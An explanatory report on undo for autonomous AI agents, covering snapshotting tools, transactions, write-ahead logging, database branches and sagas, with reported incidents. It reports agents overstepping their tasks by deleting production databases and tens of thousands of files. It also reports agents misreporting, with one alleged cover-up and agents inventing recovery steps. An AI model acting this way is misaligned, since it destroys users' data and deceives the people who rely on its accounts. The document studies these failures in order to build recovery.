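# Transactional and snapshotting filesystems as undo for autonomous AI agents

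## What it takes to undo an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Many agents work on their users' own computers, where they can change or delete nearly anything the user could, and some of what they do is wrong. Undoing an agent's work means returning files, databases and other state to what they were before the agent acted. Two older technologies can do part of this. Database transactions group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and filesystem snapshots keep an earlier version of the data readable. Since 2025, developers have also built filesystems and sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can reach) specifically for agents.

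### How an agent reaches a file

A filesystem is the part of an operating system that organises stored data into named files and directories. It occupies a volume, a storage area that holds a single filesystem and may be a whole drive, part of one, or several drives combined. Ordinary programs write to the drive by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware. On Linux, the call `unlink` removes a file's name from its directory, `rename` moves a file, and `write` puts bytes into it. A command that deletes something can be worded in countless ways, but nearly all of them end in a handful of such calls, so software that intercepts those calls can catch a deletion however the command was phrased.

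The language model only produces text. A second program, the harness, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results, and this cycle sometimes repeats hundreds of times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, distinguishes the harness's built-in tools for reading and editing files from its shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. The commands run under the user's account, and the kernel checks that account's privileges when deciding whether to permit a deletion.

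A harness may ask the user to approve each call before it runs, but many users stop wanting this. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But by the time a user interrupts, the agent may already have made changes that need to be undone.

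### A clean-up that goes wrong

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up build output, the files that a compiler can regenerate from source code. The agent finds a script called `clean.sh` in the project and runs it. The script deletes the `build` directory, as the developer wanted, but also deletes the source code. It then marks the current version as withdrawn in the company's release database and emails customers about the withdrawal, attaching a build log that contains a password. It exits without an error. The example is invented but not far-fetched. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also destroyed a year of lecture notes.

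The source files are restorable from a saved copy, if there is one. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. Files on a private machine usually satisfy the last of these. (The build output needs no copy, since the developer can run the compiler again.)

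A program between the script and the mail server could have held the email in a queue until someone approved the work. Sending an email is what the database researcher Jim Gray called a "real" action in *The Transaction Concept* (1981), where his examples were cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. He wrote that a system must defer such actions until it is certain that the surrounding work won't be undone. The system described in *Atomix* (2026), which manages agents' tool calls, applies the same rule to emails and money transfers. The agent gets confirmation that its call is queued, and the call goes out only at the end.

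Only a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an earlier one, can correct the database row. By the time the developer looks, the company's download page has read the row and stopped offering the program. The developer can quickly set the row back, but customers who visited in the meantime found nothing to download, and some may need an explanation. Gray's example is an underpaid employee, whose employer runs another transaction to pay the difference. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, defines a compensable action as one that has no exact inverse but has some follow-up that leaves the world in an acceptable state, so someone has to decide what is acceptable.

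The password leak cannot be undone once a customer has opened the log. The company should change the password, but that does not make the customer forget it or reverse anything the customer did with it before the change.

Which of these kinds a command belongs to depends on the circumstances. The email could be held until it was sent; afterwards the company could correct the false announcement but not recall the password. The source files can be restored only if a copy exists. Waghmare and Sufi found the same dependence on circumstances when they closed and reopened a browser tab. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor came back in none of the three.

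Estimates of how much of agents' work is irreversible differ widely, mainly because they count different things. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' software, and its model classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The model judged each call without the rest of the session. Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls, and their draft labels put 115 of 536 tools (21%) in the irreversible class. Those labels are shaky, since only 75 of 148 ratings matched when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help. The two figures are compatible if agents seldom use the irreversible tools. Even 0.8% is not negligible over a long session, since it means an average of one irreversible call in every 125, though such calls surely cluster in some kinds of work.

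### Terms for saving and restoring

Copy-on-write means writing changed data to a new place and leaving the old copy intact. A snapshot is a preserved version of files, or of a whole volume, at one moment. It can cover any defined collection of data, according to the *snapshot* entry in SNIA's storage industry dictionary. With copy-on-write, a snapshot can take up little space because it shares all unchanged data with the live files.

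A checkpoint saves the state of a running sandbox, including its files and the memory of its processes. Makers of coding tools use the word more loosely. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a "checkpoint" preserves the files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not those changed by shell commands. Rewinding to such a checkpoint after the clean-up would not restore source files that only the script had touched.

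A transaction is a group of operations that takes effect entirely or not at all. A commit makes its changes permanent, and an abort discards them. Rollback means returning state to an earlier snapshot, to a checkpoint or to the start of a transaction. It restores only the state that the snapshot, checkpoint or transaction covered. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes the agent's context, which a harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which may not go back with it. For example, a harness can remove the last hour of an agent's conversation while the files the agent changed in that hour stay changed.

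Staging means keeping changes separate from the real files or services until someone commits them. If the harness had staged the clean-up, `clean.sh` would have deleted the source code only from the agent's view of the project, and the developer would have seen the deletion in a list of proposed changes.

### Crashes and completed mistakes

Much of the machinery behind transactions is designed to handle interruptions. If the power fails after a bank's computer has debited one account but before it has credited the other, the recovery software finds no commit record for the transaction and reverses the debit using a log of old values. The software needs no rules about banking to do this, because the missing record is enough to identify the transaction as unfinished.

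Every step of `clean.sh` ran without interruption or error, and the database committed the changed row as usual. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this situation with a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a small database program. The tool committed each update before it returned, so a ROLLBACK command sent afterwards had no open transaction to act on. Gray expected people to abort transactions over mistakes such as data-entry errors, but only before the commit. After the commit, Gray's remedy is a compensating transaction, and someone must first work out what needs compensating.

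Human administrators had this problem long before agents did. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) cited studies that attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error, and described an e-mail server they had built whose operator could undo mistakes. The server restores all of its stored data to an earlier snapshot, the operator makes repairs, and the server replays the mail deliveries and user actions it has logged since the snapshot. Brown and Patterson preferred restoring everything to reversing selected changes because it requires no knowledge of what went wrong. The same reasoning applies well to a shell script whose effects nobody listed in advance. Replay is harder to apply to a developer's other work on the same machine, which might involve any kind of change, while an e-mail server receives a narrow set of well-defined requests that it can log and repeat.

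### Four conditions for undo

Undoing a completed mistake requires a saved copy of the old state, kept where the agent cannot reach it. Someone must notice the mistake while that copy still exists, and restoring it must not destroy good work done since.

Undoing a deletion requires a copy made beforehand, because the deletion also destroys the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same systems, splits each tool into three parts. The first saves whatever the reversal will need, the second does the work, and the third can restore the old state. Before a command that drops a database, the first part saves the tables and their rows. This works when the tool's author knows what the tool will change. But a shell tool runs whatever the model writes, and a harness cannot tell from the command `./clean.sh` which files to copy. Mechanisms that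 save everything on a volume, or save each file at the moment a program changes it, are appealing because they don't need to know this in advance.

Keeping the copy out of reach is hard when the agent has the user's privileges. Programmers mostly rely on Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. Git stores that history in an ordinary directory named `.git`, usually inside the project itself, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite it like any other directory. A script that removed the whole project folder would remove the history too. A copy on another machine is safer, unless the agent can find the credentials for that machine. Snapshots also need to be copied to a different device to protect against drive failure, according to the Blocks and Files glossary entry *Snapshot*.

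In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it at once, 10% noticed it later and 8% did not notice it themselves. Security researchers reported the cases in the last group. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people do not report losses they have not discovered. Users cannot rely on the agent to alert them, because in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Saved copies also expire. Claude Code by default deletes a session's file snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one. That is ample time to notice a missing source directory, but perhaps not one wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

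The danger to later work is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the restoration appears to succeed. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, made a second, legitimate edit, and then restored the saved version. This erased the second edit in all eight trials. A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's change and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, dropping a table that the agent had created also erased a row added to it afterwards, and the database then looked as it had before the agent began. These were small constructed cases, so they show that the loss can happen but don't show how often it does. Gray had already recognised in 1981 that undoing one transaction should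 leave a later transaction's update to the same item in place. Gray knew of a solution for additions and subtractions, which give the same result in any order, but wrote that nobody knew how far it would generalise.

These conditions conflict. Snapshotting the whole volume is the surest way to save the right file, but rolling the whole volume back also discards the user's other work since the snapshot. That loss grows each day the problem goes unnoticed. For the clean-up, the developer would want the source directory from an hour ago and everything else as it is now, which is more demanding than rolling everything back an hour.

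Much of the machinery for undoing an agent's work is decades old. Snapshots became a common feature of storage systems. Microsoft built transactions into the Windows filesystem but later deprecated them, and few others took up the work of researchers who extended transactions to whole operating systems. In theory, a transaction suits an agent's task better than a snapshot, since it would let the developer accept all of the clean-up or none of it. Why, then, did programmers adopt snapshots instead? Developers of agents could also put their effort into training them to read `clean.sh` before running it, and a sufficiently careful agent would seldom need undo. Does making the environment reversible prevent more harm than making the agent careful?

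## Data that agents have destroyed, and what their tools could restore

Nobody keeps a register of the data that agents have destroyed, so most of the evidence comes from people who complained in public. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 complaints and warnings from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

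### What the 290 reports contain

Of the 290 reports, 158 were incidents, in which an agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 were exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had yet shown causing damage. Zhong and colleagues analysed 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions as they went. Their damage figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each leaves out reports where the answer was unknown.

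Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%. Agents replaced source files with placeholder stubs, emptied files, or wrote generated data over real data. Deletion made up 39%, and the remaining 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords and API keys. In 42% of reports, the harm reached beyond the agent's project to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). One agent removed the entire build toolchain while trying to fix a missing header file.

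About 31% of the losses were easy to reverse, for instance with `git checkout`, which restores a file from a project's Git history. Another 29% took the user substantial effort to reverse, such as finding and restoring a backup. The other 40% could not be fully reversed. In 23% of all cases, the user lost everything affected, as when an agent deleted personal files that had no backup. In 17%, the user lost part of it, often recent work not yet saved in Git.

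Some agents carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% of the reports that recorded a reaction, the agent recognised the harm and apologised. In 11%, it gave a false account, sometimes by inventing steps for recovering the data. Users who lose a directory may well ask the agent whether they can recover it, but the answer is unreliable.

Zhong and colleagues also traced causes across all 290 reports. The model contributed to 168, most often by doing something the user had not intended. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because `~` is shell shorthand for that directory. The harness contributed to 218 reports, and 77 of these involved a rule that restricted the built-in tools but did not apply to the shell. Users contributed to 105 by approving actions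 they had not examined or could not interpret.

At least 96 reports must involve both the model and the harness, since the two counts add up to 386. In a typical case, the model chooses a wrong action and the harness fails to stop it, so the larger count for harnesses does not show that better harnesses would prevent more harm than better models. A more careful model alone could not have prevented the failure in one group of 28 reports, where the harness dropped the user's instruction from the model's context while condensing a long session.

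These percentages describe complaints rather than agents' ordinary work. A developer who quickly restores a lost file from Git has little reason to post about it, so the 40% figure almost certainly overstates how often an agent's mistake is permanent. The 49 exploits are demonstrations rather than accidents, and they probably raise the share of leaks, since secrets are an obvious target for an attacker. Some biases work in the opposite direction, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about their losses. The counts also can't be used to rank the tools. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for 61, but nobody can turn those numbers into rates without knowing how many people used each tool and where they tend to complain.

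### Databases deleted from live services

Single incidents show more clearly which condition for undo failed. In July 2025 a startup founder reported that a coding assistant from Replit had deleted the startup's production database, which its live service ran on. The founder also accused the assistant of trying to cover this up, as Gil (2026) recalled in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. If that account is accurate, the agent also put at risk one condition for undo, that someone notices the damage in time. Replit has since built a snapshot engine. A year later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*.

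The loss at PocketOS in April 2026 is better documented. PocketOS sells software to car-rental businesses and kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. An agent deleted the storage volume that held the production data. Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, wrote that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it had treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), an anonymous copy of the founder's post, includes the agent's answer when the founder asked for an explanation. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only "staging", a separate environment for trying out changes, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own past action is weak evidence of what caused it, but the missing check is consistent with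 Abdelwahab's account.

The deletion also removed the backups. According to the founder, Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and the newest copy that PocketOS could still restore was three months old. Railway's *Backups* explains that customers can schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups, but a frequent schedule doesn't protect data if one request deletes the original and all its copies. The backups failed here because they were within the agent's reach.

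More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS's founder whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware later reported that PocketOS had its data back. Railway had used its own disaster backups, which it keeps even for customers who have configured none, according to a customer who cited the company's account in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (2026). PocketOS did not control those backups, so its agent did not either.

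Before the PocketOS incident, Railway customers had 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made in the company's dashboard, but could not reverse one made by a program through the API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, and described API deletion as immediate and permanent. Railway nonetheless recovered PocketOS's volume, so "permanent" apparently meant that the customer could not reverse the deletion, not that every copy was gone. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to API deletions. Such a delay uses some of the provider's storage but does not depend on the agent's judgement.

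Railway's safeguard does not cover every way of losing a database, though. The customer who cited the PocketOS recovery had run `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, which deletes a group of tables and whatever depends on them. A reply in the thread pointed out that the safeguard applies when someone deletes a volume. The `DROP` command had changed the data inside a volume that still existed.

### The 48,000 files

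In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script that would delete the old mirror first.

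The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows feature that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the drive. The script followed the junctions instead of deleting them, and erased the live project's files in the folders they led to. The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror, which the agent had meant to delete, and the rest to the project.

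SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the deletions also reached the project's `.git` directory and left its history unrecoverable. The developer had no current copy on another machine. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had finished by then. Nobody has independently confirmed the number of files, and the developer has since deleted the Reddit post that described the loss, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* noted. The mechanism is still plausible, and it illustrates how little a user can learn from reading a command before approving it. A person who read "delete the old mirror" would have had no reason to object.

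In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user described a similar accident in which the data was recoverable. The user asked Codex to move one project folder and afterwards found other files missing from the folder above it. Copies remained on a network drive and in Syncthing, a program that keeps files the same across several machines. Synchronisation is a risky substitute for backup, because it can spread a deletion as readily as a new file.

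### The television season

The most widely repeated story of 2026 about an agent destroying data may not involve an agent. In October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had allegedly given the agent access to its server. Other outlets repeated the report, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

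The broadcaster TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing of the claim about AI (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then told Aftonbladet that the cause was still unclear and that the big problem was a failed backup. After an investigation, TV4 blamed human error and ruled out AI (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). A named broadcaster's investigation deserves more weight than anonymous sources, although TV4 and Mastiff both have an interest in how the story makes them look.

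Whoever deleted the edit, Mastiff lacked the most basic requirement for restoring it, a working copy. The company had a backup but didn't discover that it was faulty until it was needed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but TV4 had to move the premiere from 22 November into 2027. Recreating an edit from footage takes people months, and the result will not be quite the same.

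### How coding tools undo their own changes

Several makers of coding tools have built an undo command that does not depend on the user remembering to save anything. A common design uses a second Git repository, hidden from the user and separate from the project's own. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, works roughly as follows, according to OpenCode's *Snapshots*:

1. Just before each call to the model, OpenCode records the contents of the eligible files in the session's folder.
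2. The model responds, and its tool calls change files, whether through an editing tool or the shell.
3. When that step succeeds or fails, OpenCode records the folder again. It compares the two records and lists the paths that differ.
4. If the user types `/undo`, OpenCode puts each listed file back as it was before the first step being undone, and removes any file that did not exist then.

OpenCode commits the rollback only when the user submits the next prompt. Until then, the user can cancel it with `/redo`.

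Git suits this job because it stores each file's contents under a name computed from those contents, so two snapshots share one stored copy of any unchanged file. Docker Agent also uses a hidden Git repository, which it creates at a project's first snapshot, and it records the project folder at the start and end of each turn, according to Docker's *Snapshots*. It stores only folder listings and the file contents they refer to, and never writes a commit, so nothing appears in the developer's own history.

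A tool that compares the folder before and after a command does not need a list of the files the command will change. It can therefore restore files that only a script changed, which Claude Code's checkpoints cannot do.

There are large exceptions, and they are almost the same for both tools.

| | OpenCode | Docker Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots on by default | Yes | No |
| What undo reverses | Files and conversation | Files only |
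| Eligible files changed by shell commands | Restores | Restores |
| Files that Git ignores | Does not restore | Does not restore |
| New files over 2 MiB | Does not restore | Does not restore |
| Files outside the working directory | Does not restore | Does not restore |
| Databases and running processes | Does not restore | Does not restore |

Both tools also cannot restore files unless the folder belongs to a Git repository, because they rely on the project's settings to decide which files to cover. Developers tell Git to ignore build output because it is not worth keeping, and password files because they should never end up in a shared history. But a password file may exist nowhere else, and Zhong and colleagues note that ignored files are often the sensitive or large ones. The size limit is also practical, because Git has to scan the folder for changes, then process and copy every changed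 file, and the work grows with the number and size of the files.

Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, try to prevent some of the changes that these snapshots don't cover. According to Zhong and colleagues' comparison of harnesses, both agents' built-in tools block writes outside the project. Codex also runs shell commands in a sandbox by default, but if a command fails there, it offers to rerun it without the sandbox. Gemini CLI's sandbox is optional. Neither restriction protects files inside the project.

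Restoring files can also destroy later work. OpenCode restores only the paths that the agent's steps changed, which is safer than resetting the whole folder, but it can overwrite later edits to those paths. It also seems likely to attribute some of a developer's edits to the agent, because a before-and-after comparison has no obvious way to distinguish the agent's changes from those made in another window while the model is working. If capturing a snapshot fails, the session continues and that step may have nothing to restore. OpenCode describes snapshots as "a convenience, not a transaction or backup", and advises users to commit important work before using `/undo`.

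### Which losses this undo would have covered

In the hypothetical clean-up, an undo in OpenCode or Docker Agent would restore the source code. It usually would not restore the `build` directory, which does no harm, and it would not affect the release database or the emails.

Neither tool would have helped Replit's customer or PocketOS, because the lost data was in a database or on a cloud provider's volume. The tools also could not have restored the television season, even if an agent had deleted it, because finished video is far larger than 2 MiB and few editors keep it in a Git repository.

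Among the four incidents, the 48,000 files are the best candidate for recovery. If the agent had been working in the live project with snapshots switched on, the hidden repository would probably have held most of the source files, since both tools store it outside the project. Large data sets, anything Git ignored and the project's own history would still have been lost. Both tools also need a working Git repository in the project, and the script had wrecked it. `/undo` might therefore not have run until someone repaired or recreated the repository. The saved contents would have been on the drive, but the developer might have needed to extract them by hand. Nobody appears to have tested this case.

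By Zhong and colleagues' figures, 42% of the wider set of reports involved harm outside the project, so undo confined to the project folder could have fully reversed roughly 58% at most. The share is lower once cases involving ignored files, new large files and leaked secrets are excluded. An ordinary `git checkout` could already fix many of the remaining cases. The hidden repository mainly helps by saving work that the developer had not yet committed, which Zhong and colleagues give as an example of partial loss. This is useful because such work is often the most recent and has no other copy.

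Storing the hidden repository outside the project protects it from a script that deletes the project folder. But Docker Agent keeps it in the user's home directory by default, where an agent with the user's privileges can delete it. Some of the 290 reports describe agents that erased the whole home directory.

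## How databases undo work: transactions and compensation

A database transaction guarantees atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, or ACID for short. Suppose Ana transfers money to Ben. Atomicity means the bank both takes the money from Ana and gives it to Ben, or does neither. Consistency means the transfer follows the bank's rules, such as that no balance may fall below zero. Isolation means transactions running at the same time do not interfere with each other. At the strictest isolation level, the result is the same as if they had run one after another. Durability means a crash cannot lose the transfer once the bank has confirmed it.

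The need for isolation is easy to miss, because two transactions can each be correct and still go wrong together. Suppose Ana's employer pays in wages of 200 during the transfer:

1. The transfer reads Ana's balance, 500.
2. The wage payment reads the same balance, 500.
3. The wage payment adds 200, writes 700 and commits.
4. The transfer subtracts 100 from the 500 it read, writes 400 and commits.

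Ana should have 600 but has 400. The database has no error to report, since both transactions succeeded and no balance is below zero. A lock prevents this. If the transfer locks Ana's balance before reading it, the wage payment has to wait. (Many databases apply looser rules by default, to reduce waiting, and leave programmers to ask for stricter ones.)

A transaction keeps its locks on changed data until it ends, which makes exact undo safe. If the transfer unlocked Ana's balance early, the wages could arrive before the transfer failed, and restoring the old 500 would erase them. While the lock holds, nobody else can change the balance, so the database can restore the old value without checking for other changes. Waghmare and Sufi's text file had no lock, and restoring it erased the second edit.

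### The write-ahead log

A database changes data in memory first and copies it to the drive later, in blocks called pages. A crash can therefore leave the drive with changes from an unfinished transaction, or without changes from a finished one. The database repairs both problems using a log, a file where it adds a record of each change. A typical record holds undo information for reversing the change and redo information for repeating it. For Ana's payment, these could be the old balance, 500, and the new one, 400, or the record could instead describe the operation, "subtract 100".

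*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method that IBM built, to varying degrees, into its DB2 database and several other systems. It uses write-ahead logging, which means that the undo information must be in safe storage before the changed page overwrites the old one on the drive. A transaction does not count as committed until its log records, including a final commit record, are in safe storage, but its changed pages can be written to the drive later.

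Suppose Cleo has 300 and Dev has 80, and Cleo pays Dev 50 while Ana pays Ben 100. The power fails just after Ana's transfer commits. At that point, the log contains the following entries:

| No. | Transfer | What changed | Undo | Redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana to Ben | Ana's balance | 500 | 400 |
| 2 | Cleo to Dev | Cleo's balance | 300 | 250 |
| 3 | Ana to Ben | Ben's balance | 200 | 300 |
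| 4 | Cleo to Dev | Dev's balance | 80 | 130 |
| 5 | Ana to Ben | Commit | – | – |

Assume that each account has its own page, and that the database had copied only Ben's and Cleo's new pages to the drive. The drive then shows Ana with 500, Ben with 300, Cleo with 250 and Dev with 80. That is 50 more than the four of them own. Recovery makes three passes:

1. **Analysis.** The database reads the log and finds a commit record for Ana's transfer but none for Cleo's.
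2. **Redo.** It goes through the records in order and repeats every change that the drive lacks. Each page carries the number of the last log record applied to it, so the database can tell that Ben's and Cleo's pages are up to date. It sets Ana's balance to 400 and Dev's to 130.
3. **Undo.** It works backwards through the unfinished transfer, setting Dev's balance to 80 and then Cleo's to 300.

Recovery has kept Ana's payment and removed Cleo's. Although the credit to Dev is soon reversed, applying it first returns every page to its state at the crash, so undo can proceed without checking which changes had reached the drive.

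The database also logs each reversal in a record that points to the next change to reverse. When it reverses Dev's credit, it writes record 6, which points to record 2. If the power fails again once record 6 is in safe storage, the next recovery resumes at record 2 and doesn't reverse Dev's credit again. Writing "80" twice would do no harm, but if the log had stored "add 50", reversing it twice would take 50 of Dev's own money.

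IBM's earlier System R used copy-on-write for recovery. Mohan and colleagues preferred to overwrite pages and keep a log, partly because copy-on-write took more space and made backups disruptive.

### Savepoints and old versions

A savepoint is a point inside a transaction that the database can return to without abandoning the whole transaction. In ARIES, a savepoint is the number of the latest log record when it is set, and the database returns to it by reversing the later records, newest first. DB2 typically sets a savepoint before each command that might change data, so that it can undo a command that fails halfway and keep the rest of the transaction.

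An agent could set a savepoint before every step of a task. This works while the agent tries one thing at a time, but returning to a savepoint discards all later work, so the agent cannot keep two attempts and compare them. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested databases on five simulated agent workloads. Savepoints could handle only the two in which the agent discards each attempt before starting the next.

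Many databases also use multiversion storage, which keeps earlier versions of each row for a while so that readers don't have to wait for writers. If an auditor adds up Ana's and Ben's balances during the transfer, the query uses the versions that were current when it began and gets 700. Without the earlier versions or a lock, it might count Ana's balance after the debit and Ben's before the credit, and get 600. The database deletes an old version once no running transaction could need it, which may be seconds later.

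These old versions could in principle serve as lasting snapshots, but in April 2026 Ang and colleagues knew of no database that had extended them in this way. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), published in September, describes such a database, which runs inside a web browser and holds an agent's memory. The database creates a branch by recording a point in the stored history, and the agent can later merge the branch's changes or discard them.

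### After the commit

A commit releases the locks, and other transactions start to use the result. Suppose Ben pays 250 in rent to a landlord at the same bank, which leaves him with 50. The log may still contain the balances from before Ana's payment, but restoring them would give Ben 200 while the landlord kept the rent, and the bank's accounts would hold 250 too much. Subtracting 100 from Ben's current balance would preserve the rent payment but leave him at −50, which breaks the bank's rule. The database can't resolve this from the log, so it stops offering automatic undo at the commit.

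The database can still return to an earlier moment through point-in-time recovery, which starts from an old backup, replays the log and stops just before the mistake. Mohan and colleagues describe nearly the same procedure for a failed drive, except that the replay continues to the end of the log. An administrator can make the backup while transactions are running, because the replay corrects any half-finished changes in the copy.

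This discards later work, as rolling back a whole volume does. Administrators can keep that work by restoring into a second database and copying only the lost rows back, but for a large database the second copy takes hours and a lot of storage.

A database branch is a writable copy-on-write version of the whole database, so it needs extra storage only for data that changes. Pierce explains in *Database Branching in Postgres* that a branch in Databricks's Lakebase service that changes 50 MB of a 500 GB database takes up about 50 MB of extra storage. The branch can start from any moment in a configurable restore window. Someone who drops a table could branch from a minute earlier, copy the table out and delete the branch, while the live database kept all its newer data. A service like this could probably have spared the Railway customer who ran `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`.

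Neon, another provider, creates branches from the write-ahead log. Its storage servers can rebuild any page by replaying log records, so creating a branch mostly means marking a position in the log. The branch shares the records before that position with its parent and adds its own records from there. Neon must keep the old records for as long as any branch depends on them.

### Branches and restores for agents

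In 2025, a customer accused Replit's coding assistant of deleting a production database. Replit's agent can now edit only a separate development database, according to the company's *Production Databases*. The production database runs on Neon and has its own point-in-time restore.

According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint includes the project's files, the agent's conversation and the contents of the database. However, a rollback restores the development database only if the user selects it, and does not automatically restore the production database. This default protects rows added since the checkpoint, but it can leave old code running against tables it was not written for.

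The agent can still affect production indirectly. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent wrongly deletes a column in development, publishing could therefore destroy the real data in that column. A point-in-time restore could bring the column back, but it would also erase any orders or sign-ups made after the restore point.

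Each branch has its own connection string, the address and credentials that programs use to reach it, so making a branch the new live database also requires updating those programs. Neon recommends snapshots to platforms that save versions of an agent's work, because restoring a snapshot into the main branch keeps the existing connection string.

Agents use branching and rollback heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks, which works out to about two and a half times as many rollbacks per branch. Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin report in *How agentic software development will change databases* that Databricks sees an average of about ten branches per database project, with some nested more than 500 deep.

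Current databases perform poorly when an agent explores many alternatives at once. In Ang and colleagues' tests, no database completed all five workloads within the two-hour limit. One workload searched a tree of possible plans, creating a new branch for each of 1,000 steps. Neon completed 33 steps because its hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at a time. Dolt, which stores data much as Git does, created branches 25 times faster than Neon, but its reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated, and it completed 170 steps.

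Undo is much less demanding than such a search because it needs a series of earlier states but rarely needs more than one open at once. The benchmark's failures are therefore weak evidence against using branches to recover from an agent's mistakes.

### Why not one long transaction?

An agent could do a whole task inside one transaction and commit it after the user had checked the work. Databases handle this badly because their designers expected transactions to be short. An agent's transaction might stay open for an hour, much of it spent waiting for the model, and every row it had changed would stay locked. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains that long transactions hold on to resources and significantly delay the shorter, more common ones.

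Deadlocks also become more likely. If the agent has locked Ana's balance and needs Ben's, while a transfer has locked Ben's and needs Ana's, neither can continue until the database rolls one back. If it rolls back the agent's transaction, the agent could lose an hour's work. Some databases avoid many locks by checking for conflicts only at commit, but a long transaction is more likely to fail that check because more of the data has changed since it began.

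Long transactions also cause problems with multiversion storage. The database has to keep every old version that the open transaction might still read, so, as Ang and colleagues note, it cannot clear away obsolete data. If the computer crashes near the end of the task, recovery has to reverse an hour of changes.

### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they named a saga. Each short transaction commits on its own and has a compensating transaction. If one step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps already completed, normally in reverse order.

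Suppose a shop handles an order in three steps. It takes the last lamp out of stock, charges the customer's card and books a courier. If the booking fails, the shop refunds the card and then adds one lamp to the current stock count, so the count still reflects any deliveries and sales made in the meantime. Each step holds its locks only briefly, so other orders barely wait.

The shop gives up isolation in return. A second customer who looks for the lamp while the order is in progress finds none and buys one elsewhere. If the order then fails, the compensating transactions correct the stock count, but the shop has still lost the second customer's sale. Another program may have read the stock count as zero and ordered more lamps, and the saga has no record of that program. The first customer may see a charge and a refund on the card statement, whereas an aborted transaction would have left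 neither.

Programmers also have to write a compensating transaction for each step, whereas a database derives its undo records automatically. *Atomix* points out that compensation works only if every effect is reversible and has correct code to reverse it.

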